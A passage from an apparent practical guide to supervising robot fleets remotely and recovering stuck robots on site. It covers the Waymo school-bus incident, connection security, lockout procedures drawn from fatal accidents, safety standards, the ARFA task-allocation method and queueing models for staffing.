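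All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff give help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests would be a poor measure of performance, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that the numbers could be misleading because companies count requests for help differently.

These objections have some merit, but companies could answer most of them by publishing how many requests their vehicles made and how many times a vehicle used a person's answer. Motional published only a breakdown of its remote interactions by type. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that the software has become better at avoiding obstacles, but we can't tell from it whether the total number of interactions has fallen. Someone buying warehouse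 robots can insist on both numbers in the contract.

Markey's office criticised the companies for setting their own limits on delay without a federal standard. It argued that a slow connection could give an agent an outdated picture, and that vehicles that stop when they lose contact evidently depend on remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and was preparing legislation.

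The companies replied that their vehicles don't need remote help to stay safe. Aurora wrote that an unanswered request should not affect a truck's safety, because the truck can make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox wrote that its vehicles would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent giving it had seen old pictures.

If the companies are right, delay matters much less for advice than for steering. Half a second makes little difference to an exchange that already takes several seconds. But the companies are making two claims, that a vehicle is safe when it gets no answer and that it will reject a dangerous answer.

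### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions was legally required to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident.

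An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause.

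In this case, the car would have stayed safe without a reply, since it had already stopped and could have kept waiting. The case contradicts the claim that a vehicle will reject dangerous advice. The car's software requested help because it couldn't interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car could still have braked for a child in its path, but a clear road doesn't show that passing the bus is safe or legal.

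Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in the United States, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain this error. An ordinary connection delay seems an unlikely cause too, because the bus stood there long enough for several cars to pass. The preliminary report leaves open whether the agent had a poor or frozen picture.

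The wording of the question may have added to the problem, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that remote guidance needs a form that vehicles can interpret without ambiguity. The question should be just as clear to the person answering it. It would be better to ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, with "can't tell" as an answer to each that keeps the autonomous vehicle waiting.

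Waymo's cars have also had problems with school buses, though remote staff may have played no part in them. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, which it said it had finished installing the month before. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew about happened after the installation.

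Relying on the software alone would therefore not have solved the problem. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. This is also the right test for a workplace, because a careful supervisor and a good robot can still work poorly together if each relies on the other to catch mistakes.

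Suppose a carrier stops at a doorway and asks its supervisor whether the people beyond it have finished moving a patient. A wrong "no" makes the carrier wait a little longer, but a wrong "yes" may send it into the middle of the transfer. The carrier should therefore require stronger evidence to proceed than to wait.

One option is to ask a second supervisor before the robot proceeds. If each supervisor is wrong one time in 50 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 times. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake. Calling someone on the ward would be better. A remote supervisor should not be able to switch off the sensors that stop the robot when someone gets too close.

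Waiting for remote help can be unsafe even when no one gives the robot a wrong answer. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer scanned a code on the car to contact the company, got in and drove it away. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

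Whether the vehicles are safe without a reply, as the companies say, therefore depends on where they stop. A hospital carrier that stops across the entrance to an emergency department may endanger no one beside it and still delay a patient's treatment.

### Protecting the connection

A remote connection lets people outside the building influence machines inside it. The site has to ensure that only authorized people can use the connection, and that a late or mistaken command does limited harm. The seven companies' letters describe protections for road vehicles, nearly all of which would also suit a warehouse or a hospital.

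Authentication checks who or what is at each end of a connection. May Mobility requires digital certificates from both the vehicle and the system contacting it, so a computer without a valid certificate can't simply pretend to be the control centre. Waymo and Tesla require staff to use a physical security device as well as another proof of identity. Each Waymo agent's account unlocks only the functions the agent has qualified to use. At a workplace, someone who identifies parcels wouldn't need an account that can restart the whole fleet.

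The robot itself should enforce limits on commands, because a software fault or an intruder could bypass limits that exist only on the supervisor's screen. Tesla's cars check connection quality and the vehicle's state before they accept direct control, and they restrict speed and acceleration. In the procedure described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the vehicle must approve the method of control, then monitors the driver's commands and can intervene.

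Aurora has gone further and designed its trucks without any remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so neither its own staff nor an intruder can drive one remotely. If remote advice can't get a truck moving again, someone has to travel to it. That could take hours on a motorway, but may take only a few minutes in a warehouse. Many workplaces could therefore do without teleoperation and avoid its risks.

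Commands also need an expiry time. Suppose a crew chief clicks on a parcel, but a worker moves the pile before the delayed answer reaches the arm. The arm would reach for whatever is now in that spot. To prevent this, each answer should carry the number of the request and the time of the picture, and the arm should discard the answer if the request has closed or a new picture shows that the pile has moved. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. Numbering the commands also prevents a robot from repeating a nudge that the network delivered twice.

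Teleoperation commands need much shorter expiry times. If a carrier moving at half a metre a second keeps following its last command for two seconds after the signal drops, it travels a metre with nobody in control. If it starts braking after 0.2 seconds, it travels ten centimetres plus its braking distance. When the connection returns, the robot should ignore any commands that built up during the outage.

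The log should show what the person saw, the exact question, the answer, the time of each step and what the robot did next. Without the exact wording, nobody could have noticed the ambiguity in the school-bus question. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the recording to their user ID. May Mobility records its agents' screens and adds their proposals to the vehicle's log.

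Such recordings may show employees or patients, so a site also has to decide who can watch them and when to delete them. Motional limits its agents to outside cameras and sensors, with no view or sound from the passenger cabin. A hospital could block remote video while a robot is in a patient's room, but would then need someone nearby to help if the robot got stuck there.

Finally, the robot needs a plan for losing contact. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. An arm can usually finish putting down its parcel and wait. A carrier under remote control should stop at once. If it is blocking an exit and the route is clear, its own software should then drive it to a waiting place. *TEAR* proposes keeping a learned policy on the robot so that it can continue a task when the connection gets worse. The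 site can test these responses during installation by cutting the connection at awkward moments, such as when a carrier is entering a lift.

### Problems that need hands

A remote supervisor can do only what the robot's own body and sensors allow. An arm with a packing strap wrapped around its wrist probably can't untangle itself, however good the operator is. A small carrier can't lift a fallen pallet out of its way. Cleaning a lens is a particular problem, because the dirt spoils the supervisor's picture as well as the robot's. The supervisor may be able to tell that something is wrong, but not what has happened outside the camera's view.

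The driverless-vehicle companies also need people on the ground. Waymo sends roadside staff to retrieve cars that remote agents can't get moving, and Motional can send field staff. In a workplace, help is usually much closer, so the site should not let a remote supervisor struggle with a stuck robot for long.

Suppose a remote attempt takes 30 seconds and a visit from a wrangler keeps the robot stopped for five minutes. If the supervisor tries first and calls the wrangler only after failing, the attempt shortens the average stop as long as it has more than a one in ten chance of success. For a parcel that the software can't outline, the chance is probably much higher. For spilled liquid it is close to zero, so the request should go straight to the wrangler. When a robot is blocking something urgent, the wrangler should set off while the supervisor is still trying, even if some of those walks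 are unnecessary.

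## Recovering the robot on site without injury

A wrangler freeing a stopped robot has to enter space that people normally stay out of. OSHA warns that many robot accidents happen during non-routine work such as maintenance, testing and adjustment, when a worker may be within the machine's reach. Freeing a stuck robot is this kind of work, and a busy fleet may need it dozens of times a day.

### Why a motionless robot can be dangerous

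A stationary robot may have no power, be waiting for a command, or have stopped because a sensor detected something in the way. These states can look identical from the outside. If a sensor stopped the robot, removing the obstacle may restart the robot while the person who removed it still has an arm or head in the robot's path.

Fleet software may also assign a new task as soon as the robot reports that it is ready. A remote supervisor who sees only the robot's camera image may approve another attempt without knowing that someone is standing behind the arm.

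Switching off a robot's power doesn't remove all its stored energy. Raised forks can come down under their own weight, compressed air can still close a gripper, and an arm jammed against a pallet may spring back when the pallet moves. A walking humanoid can fall on the person who switches it off.

### Accident figures

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 such deaths in the official US census of fatal work injuries. In 32, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit the worker. The descriptions of 24 deaths mention maintenance, and 17 of those specify the task. Twelve of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, which are everyday jobs for a wrangler.

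Descriptions mention maintenance in 16 of the 22 deaths from 2005 onwards and 8 of the 19 before that. This is weak evidence that recovery has become more dangerous, because the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011 and earlier descriptions may have left out that detail. The number of deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years while yearly robot installations worldwide rose roughly eightfold, so the risk per robot has probably fallen.

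Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet.

The largest collection, *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), also covers less serious injuries. Of its 1,076 claims, 85% involved no more than a week off work, and only 64 concerned mobile robots. The robot had no power in 28% of the claims that recorded whether it had power. Switching a robot off doesn't prevent someone from tripping over a cable or straining their back while lifting a part.

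Falls made up 11% of the Ohio claims but 30% of the cost, although five accidents in construction accounted for about half of the cost of falls. Overexertion made up another 21% of claims. A site that plans only for the robot's movement will miss many injuries. It also needs a clear floor, decent lighting and a rule about when a second person should help lift.

These figures mostly describe factory robots. Healthcare accounted for 12 of the Ohio claims, and transport, warehousing and utilities together for only four. None of the three studies counted how often people entered a robot's space, so a warehouse or hospital can't use them to estimate the risk of a single recovery. The figures are still a good reason to treat clearing a jam as dangerous work.

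### Three deaths

In December 2015 a worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State went to a driverless forklift that had stopped and sounded its alarm. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), based on preliminary data, describes what investigators believe happened. Strips of plastic often tore off the pallet wrapping and hung from the forks, where the vehicle's sensors detected them as obstacles. The man probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered, to pull out a strip. Once the strip was gone, the vehicle resumed its task and lowered its forks, crushing him.

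The manufacturer instructed workers in its manual to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, which would have kept the vehicle still until someone reset it by hand. A label on the vehicle also warned people not to stand under the forks. After the death, according to a slideshow by the Washington State FACE Program, the company trained its staff to use the emergency stop first and gave them a long-handled cutting tool so that they no longer had to reach under the forks. The tool seems more dependable than the training because it keeps people out of danger even when they forget the emergency stop, though wrapping that didn't tear would have been better still.

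Six months later, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, entered a robot cell at the car-parts maker Ajin in Alabama to deal with a sensor fault. A machine in the cell started up, and a robot arm struck and killed her. Three co-workers had gone in with her, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023). None of the four had carried out lockout/tagout, in which workers cut off a machine's energy, lock the switch in the off position and attach a warning tag.

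Ajin had written a lockout procedure but did not enforce it. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did so twice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. The company pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout rule. A court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. The court also put the company on probation for three years, with weekly safety inspections.

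The third death happened in September 2026 at Ottogi SF, a food factory in South Korea. Two workers entered the work area of a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods on pallets, to inspect a fault. One finished, came out and pressed the reset button, believing his colleague had come out too. The arm pinned the colleague against a pallet, and he died four days later, as NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reports from the company's disclosure.

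The regional broadcaster KNN (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, adds that the labour ministry found nobody had locked or tagged the machine. The man worked for a contractor and normally drove a forklift. Police and the ministry are still investigating why he was inspecting a robot.

Informal help like this is especially risky for people who are new to a site. In Ohio, temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 of the claims, and Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and knowledge of the workplace. A site should name the people, including contractors, who may enter a robot's space, and tell everyone else to call one of them.

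### The recovery procedure

The following order combines the lessons of these accidents with ordinary lockout practice. The manufacturer's manual should supply the details for each machine.

1. Identify the robot. The wrangler compares the number on the request with the number on the machine, checks what else can reach the same spot, and tells someone where they are going. This prevents them from stopping arm 7 and then reaching into the path of arm 8. Telling someone matters because help may otherwise come late. After the first robot-related death in the United States, in 1979, the machine went on working and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes, according to Layne.

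2. Take control from the fleet software and remote staff. The wrangler switches the robot to local control, which should block commands from anywhere else until the wrangler gives control back. A phone call isn't enough, since the person who took it may go off shift. This step prevents someone who can't see the wrangler from moving the robot. The fleet software should also keep other vehicles away. In 2021 a worker was busy with one automated vehicle when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which cites an OSHA record.

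3. Isolate the energy if any part of the body will be where a movement could hurt it. The wrangler switches off the power, fits a personal padlock to the switch, lowers or props up anything that could fall, and lets out compressed air. They then try to start the machine, to make sure that it can't. This prevents the mistake of treating a still machine as a dead one. An older manual from OSHA describes a worker who accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, whose arm then hit the colleague's hand. The switch must also be easy to reach. One of the Ohio claims came from a worker who reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and had his hand run over.

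4. Clear the fault. The wrangler works from the side, with a tool where possible, and looks for the cause as well as the obstruction. This prevents an injury from a part that springs loose, and a second visit ten minutes later for the same torn wrapping.

5. Check the load and the robot's estimate of its position. A tote may have shifted or a gripper may have lost its hold, so a restart could drop the goods. If someone has pushed a carrier aside, its software may still place it where it stopped. The wrangler should compare the position on the screen with the real one, since an error of half a metre could send the carrier into a rack. They should also record any goods they removed, or the robot may try to deliver an empty tote.

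6. Leave the area. Everyone who went in comes out, takes off their own padlock and accounts for their tools. This prevents a restart with someone still inside. If both workers at Ottogi SF had put their own locks on the palletiser's power switch, the first man could have removed only his, and the reset button would have done nothing. Counting the tools gives people one less reason to go back. Layne mentions a worker who died on top of a robot while looking for tools left there after maintenance.

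7. Restart deliberately. One person, standing outside with a clear view, presses the reset button and then hands control back to the fleet software. Closing a gate or removing an obstacle should never be enough to start a machine that someone has just been working on. This prevents accidental starts.

8. Confirm the first cycle from outside. The wrangler watches the robot complete the movement that failed, and stops it and returns to step 2 if anything looks wrong. This prevents someone from stepping in for a closer look. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a man who adjusted a sensor in 2018 and had the operator restart the cell so that he could check his repair. He watched two complete cycles without trouble. During the third he went in, and a robot came down on his head.

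Some faults don't need the third step. For example, a worker outside a cell who pulls a box off a conveyor with a long hook may be out of every machine's reach. The site should list these faults in advance, because a wrangler in a hurry will be tempted to skip the step when it's needed.

Time pressure is probably the main reason people skip steps. In the imagined warehouse with 30 robots and 144 interventions a shift, suppose that a quarter of the interventions require someone to enter a robot's space, and that locking, testing and unlocking add three minutes each time. That comes to 108 minutes, more than a fifth of one wrangler's shift, so it will feel like a heavy burden to the wrangler. But the extra stopped time is less than 1% of the robots' combined 14,400 scheduled minutes, which is too little to justify skipping the lock. The site should include the time in its staffing plan and,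 above all, reduce the number of faults that require entry.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147 | In force since 1990 | Servicing and maintenance of machines | Employers |
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Current edition published in 2025 | Industrial robots and their cells | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
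| ISO 3691-4 | Current edition published in 2023 | Driverless industrial trucks, including many carriers | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| ISO 25785-1 | Drafting began by 2025 | Industrial robots that must balance to stay upright | Voluntary once published |
| EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230 | Adopted in 2023, due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Machines placed on the EU market | Manufacturers, importers and distributors |

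The US lockout/tagout rule applies when an unexpected start or release of stored energy could injure someone servicing a machine. It requires the employer to write a procedure, train people, supply locks and check at least once a year that the procedure is being followed. When several people work on one machine, each must have their own lock or equivalent protection. An emergency stop or selector switch doesn't count as isolation, because it acts through the control circuit and leaves the power connected.

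An exception for minor servicing during normal production makes the lockout rule hard to apply. It covers tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing the same jam ten times a shift looks routine and repetitive, so a manager may conclude that no lock is needed. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article from the robot industry's trade association, reports that people in the field can't agree on what lockout is or when the rule requires it.

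But a frequent task can still be dangerous, and the exception still requires effective protection. An interlocked gate that reliably keeps the robot still while anyone is inside might provide it, but a habit of pressing pause would not. The rule also suits a fixed cell with a power switch on the wall better than a carrier with an onboard battery. Buyers should ask to see where a lock attaches to a carrier before they place a large order.

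ISO 10218 covers the design of the robot in part 1 and of the whole installation in part 2. The installation should have reset controls outside the guarded space, placed so that the person using them can see that nobody is inside, or another way to check that the space is empty. Such a control might well have prevented the death at Ottogi SF. The 2025 edition also includes guidance on robots that share space with people, which ISO had previously published separately. But the standard is written for industry and excludes medical robots and service robots in places open to the public, so hospitals and shops can't assume that it covers their machines.

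ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for detecting people, for braking and for preparing the areas where driverless trucks run. These trucks normally restart by themselves after a person walks past, and they would be almost useless if someone had to reset them each time. Automatic restarting becomes dangerous when the obstacle is attached to the truck, as the plastic was at the bottling plant. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of areas open to the public and refers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, for those. A hospital corridor used by patients and visitors may therefore need a different assessment from the corridor to the kitchen, even for the same carrier.

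Suresh and colleagues say that robot safety standards mostly cover manufacturing, and they call for standards suited to services. Until those exist, hospitals and shops will have to rely more on their own risk assessments.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill a gap in both standards for robots that need power to stay upright. Developing an international standard usually takes about three years, so anyone buying a walking humanoid should ask how far the draft has progressed and which of its requirements the robot already meets. Meanwhile, the wrangler needs the manufacturer to explain how to get the robot sitting, lying or hanging from a support before its power goes off.

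The EU regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, has specific rules for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely, including a warning of any dangerous situation that requires intervention. The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

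These rules should prevent a remote supervisor from restarting a carrier blindly, but they leave some practical questions open. A camera counts as indirect sight, yet one on the front of a forklift might not have shown the man under its forks. It is also unclear how the limit on what supervisors may do applies to one who only suggests a route, as remote assistants for driverless cars do. And the regulation governs the machine as the supplier sells it, while other laws govern how an employer uses it, so a carrier that complies can still injure someone if the site lets a remote supervisor restart it while a wrangler is at work.

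### Choosing who helps

Nobody gets hurt inside a cell that nobody enters, so the choice between a remote and a local helper affects safety as well as speed. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, propose a method called ARFA that makes this choice automatically. It gives every available person a score for each failure and sends the request to whoever scores highest:

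score = Λ × (R − C)

The capability match, Λ, runs from 0 to 1. The software rates how much physical effort, thought and urgency the failure involves, and compares these ratings with its estimates of the person's physical ability, mental ability and responsiveness. Each estimate is a range. A rating below the range scores 1, one above it scores 0, and one inside it scores something in between. Λ is the average of the three scores. The ranges start as wide as possible because the software has no data about anyone yet, and they narrow as it observes who resolves which failures in time.

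R is higher for people who recover the robot faster, and speed matters more when the failure is urgent. It equals u(1 + τ)/(1 + u), where u is the urgency from 0 to 1, and τ is 1 minus the ratio of the person's average recovery time to a fixed time limit. C is the person's share of all the time spent on recoveries so far, so someone who has done most of the work is less likely to get the next request.

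In the simulation, one local and one remote helper dealt with 100 failures in each of 20 trials. The local helper took 10 to 50 seconds per failure and the remote helper took 40 to 90. A recovery succeeded if it finished within 100/(1 + u) seconds, where u is the failure's urgency, so the limit ranged from 50 to 100 seconds. When the software allocated failures at random, 78% of recoveries succeeded. With ARFA, 95% succeeded, and the remote helper's success rate rose from 55% to 82%.

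This is a large improvement over a weak alternative. The local helper's slowest time equals the tightest limit, so sending every request to that helper would have produced a success rate of 100%. ARFA's achievement was to come close to that rate while sharing the work. The success rates imply that it sent about 72% of the requests to the local helper, whose recoveries were shorter.

Genua and colleagues then tested the method on 20 people working in pairs. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves, and the researchers staged five kinds of failure, such as a hidden label or an item too large for the gripper. The local helper wore an augmented-reality headset, and the remote helper had two camera views and buttons for commands such as "Grasp". Both helpers solved Sudoku puzzles between requests, in place of their normal work.

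| Average result | Random allocation | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved in time, whole team | 69% | 85% |
| Failures resolved in time, remote helper | 40.5% | 55% |
| Total time the robot spent waiting for recovery | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Time to finish the whole task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Difference between the two helpers' recovery time | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |

The pairs solved Sudokus at almost the same rate under both methods, so the quicker recoveries did not visibly slow their other work. The study was small and took place in a laboratory, with participants whose average age was 25. Genua and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue and assumes the robot can assign every failure to a known type, and that they have yet to test larger teams. They also did not compare ARFA with the simple rule of asking the remote person unless the job requires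 physical work.

The formula has a further weakness. Λ is an average, so it can still be two thirds for a person who can't do the physical part. Suppose an item is too big for the gripper and only the local helper can move it. The helpers have the average times from the simulation, 30 and 65 seconds, each has done half the recovery work so far, and both meet the other two requirements. If the urgency is 0.8, the local helper scores 0.26 and the remote one 0.07, so the request goes to the local helper. If the urgency is 0.2, the scores are −0.22 and −0.18, and the request goes to the remote helper. This happens because the score is negative when R is smaller than C, and a better capability match then lowers it further.

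That would be easy to correct by first excluding anyone who can't do the job. A workplace needs to do this anyway, because ARFA has no term for injury risk and no list of who may enter a robot's space. The forklift driver at Ottogi SF could have scored well just by being nearby and available.

The local helper's speed in the experiment wouldn't carry over to a real site either. The helper was already beside the robot and had no power to isolate, whereas a wrangler may need several minutes to walk over and fit a lock. It therefore makes more sense for a site to first identify which requests need physical work on the robot, and send those only to people trained and authorised for that machine. A formula like ARFA's, without its flaw, could then choose among the eligible people according to their speed and how much they have already done.

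Handing a request from a remote supervisor to a wrangler needs particular care, because both may try to help at the same time. When the wrangler takes local control, the remote supervisor's buttons for that robot should stop working, and the screen should show the name of the person beside the robot.

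## Deciding how many supervisors a fleet needs

The imagined warehouse has 30 robots that each need help about every 100 minutes, or about 144 interventions in an eight-hour shift. If an intervention takes two minutes on average, counting both quick clicks and long walks, the work fills 288 of the shift's 480 minutes. One supervisor has time for that, but robots may still lose a lot of time waiting while the supervisor helps others.

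### The ceiling on fan-out

The usual formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working, comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They started from the time a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In the terms used here:

fan-out = MTBI ÷ time per intervention + 1

With an MTBI of 100 minutes and two-minute fixes, the fan-out is 51. Each robot runs alone for 100 minutes and then needs two minutes of the supervisor's time, so one supervisor can attend to 51 robots in each 102-minute cycle.

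This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. In practice, requests don't arrive so evenly. Fifty-one running robots would send 51 requests every 100 minutes, but one person can handle only 50. The backlog would grow until enough robots stood idle to slow the requests down. If requests came at random, about six of the 51 robots would be out of action at any moment, and a robot would wait more than ten minutes on average for help to begin.

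The time per intervention also tends to rise with the size of the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich divide this time into choosing a robot, working out what has happened to it, planning what to do and giving the instruction. They suspected that working out what has happened limits fan-out the most. This is harder in a mixed fleet, because the supervisor also has to remember what each type of robot can do. One extra minute per intervention would lower the maximum from 51 robots to 34.

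The unattended time can also be misleading. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The times were much shorter in actual use, because people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and set short trips that they trusted the robots to finish. A site should therefore take its MTBI from a log of real shifts with its own staff.

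Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ (time per intervention + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes both the queue for the supervisor and any time before the supervisor notices the problem. In one simulation, each person supervised four military aircraft. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because people were slow to notice that an aircraft needed them. The reduction was still 36% in a highly automated version where people dealt only with exceptions.

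If waits in the warehouse averaged three minutes, this formula would give a fan-out of 21. That estimate is rather cautious, because the formula counts the supervisor as occupied with the waiting robot for the whole wait, when they may be helping another. A manager also needs to know the waiting time to use the formula, and that time depends on the number of robots.

### A simple queue

A queue model estimates the waiting time. The simplest one assumes that:

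- requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate
- fixes vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones
- the supervisor helps one robot at a time, in the order in which they asked
- the supervisor has no other work and takes no breaks
- every robot asks for help as soon as it needs it.

Thirty robots send 0.3 requests a minute. At two minutes each, these keep one supervisor busy 60% of the time. The average wait is then:

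wait = time per fix × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) = 2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 3 minutes

The average stop lasts five minutes, three of waiting and two of fixing, so availability is 100 ÷ 105, or about 95%. In this model, 40% of requests get an immediate response, but 8%, or about 12 per shift, wait more than ten minutes.

A second supervisor who takes requests from the same queue cuts the average wait to about 12 seconds and raises availability to about 98%. Across 30 robots, this improvement adds slightly less output than one more robot would, so on output alone the warehouse might do better to buy a 31st robot. However, a second supervisor can cover the first one's lunch break, and can attend to a carrier in front of a fire exit while the first is busy elsewhere.

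The formula slightly overstates the wait because it assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many robots have stopped, but a stopped robot sends no new requests. A fuller model that accounts for this gives an average wait of 2.3 minutes with one supervisor and ten seconds with two. The formula's error becomes large when a supervisor can barely keep up, so the table below uses the fuller model.

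| Average fix | Supervisors | Average wait | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 2.3 minutes | 96% |
| 2 minutes | 2 | 10 seconds | 98% |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 8.3 minutes | 90% |
| 3 minutes | 2 | 36 seconds | 97% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 46 minutes | 66% |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 3.4 minutes | 92% |

When fixes take three minutes instead of two, robots wait more than three times as long for a lone supervisor. At five minutes, a third of the fleet is out of action at any time, and a second supervisor adds the output of nearly eight robots. The choice between one supervisor and two therefore depends heavily on how long fixes take, which many sites have probably never measured.

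The fix time has to include walking, isolating the energy and recording what happened. Locking adds three minutes to a quarter of interventions, which raises the average from 2 minutes to 2.75. A staffing plan based on 2 minutes would leave no time for fitting the locks.

### Long fixes, busy hours and bigger teams

The wait for a supervisor depends on the mix of short and long fixes as well as the average. If every fix took exactly two minutes, the simple model would give a wait of 1.5 minutes instead of three. If four fixes in five took 30 seconds and the fifth took eight minutes, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 4.9 minutes because robots that need only a click would be stuck behind one that needs a long visit.

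Dividing the work between a remote supervisor and a wrangler prevents this. In the same example, the remote supervisor would answer short requests after about two seconds on average, and long ones would wait just under four minutes for the wrangler. The average wait would be even shorter with two people who could each do both jobs, but someone who has walked to the far end of a warehouse can't easily answer short requests.

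In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly to run twelve real robots while improving the robots' software. A teleoperator stayed at the controls and took over when a robot needed to be shown how to recover. A floor operator watched the robots, called for takeovers and reset the objects by hand. Only the teleoperator needed long training in remote control, and neither had to keep switching between the two jobs.

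Requests also come unevenly over the day. Suppose the warehouse's robots would send 27 requests an hour for half the shift and nine for the other half, instead of a steady 18. With one supervisor and two-minute fixes, the wait would be about five and a half minutes in the busy half and under a minute in the quiet half. The average over all requests would be more than four minutes, compared with 2.3 at a steady rate. Adding a second supervisor for the busy half would cut the wait there to 24 seconds, so a part-time supervisor, or someone moved from other duties at busy times, may be enough.

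Requests can also arrive together. One badly parked pallet may stop two carriers, and if every request came in a pair, the wait in the simple model would rise from three minutes to five and a half, even though the total number of requests stayed the same. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) applied this kind of model to remote operators of driverless taxis and found that a fleet of 1,000 would need at most one operator per vehicle, even if requests arrived 500 at a time. That compares well with a safety driver in every car, but a warehouse that needed one supervisor per robot would have little reason to automate. No ordinary staffing level can handle a network failure that stops the whole fleet.

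Larger teams of supervisors can respond faster, even with the same number of robots per supervisor, because someone is more likely to be free. At 30 robots per supervisor, the average wait would be three minutes with one supervisor, just over a minute with two sharing 60 robots, and about three seconds with ten sharing 300. Several small sites can get this benefit by sharing remote supervisors, but they can't share wranglers unless the buildings are close together.

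A site can decide how long a robot may wait for a supervisor, then find the smallest team that keeps waits within that limit in the busiest hour. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) did this for remotely driven trucks. In one scenario, 125 remote drivers replaced 250 drivers in cabs. Remote driving takes a person's full attention, so the reduction came from drivers switching to other trucks between trips.

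The supervisor also needs some slack. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each fix takes two minutes, one supervisor would reach that level at 35 robots, compared with the 51 given by the original formula.

### Which robot to help first

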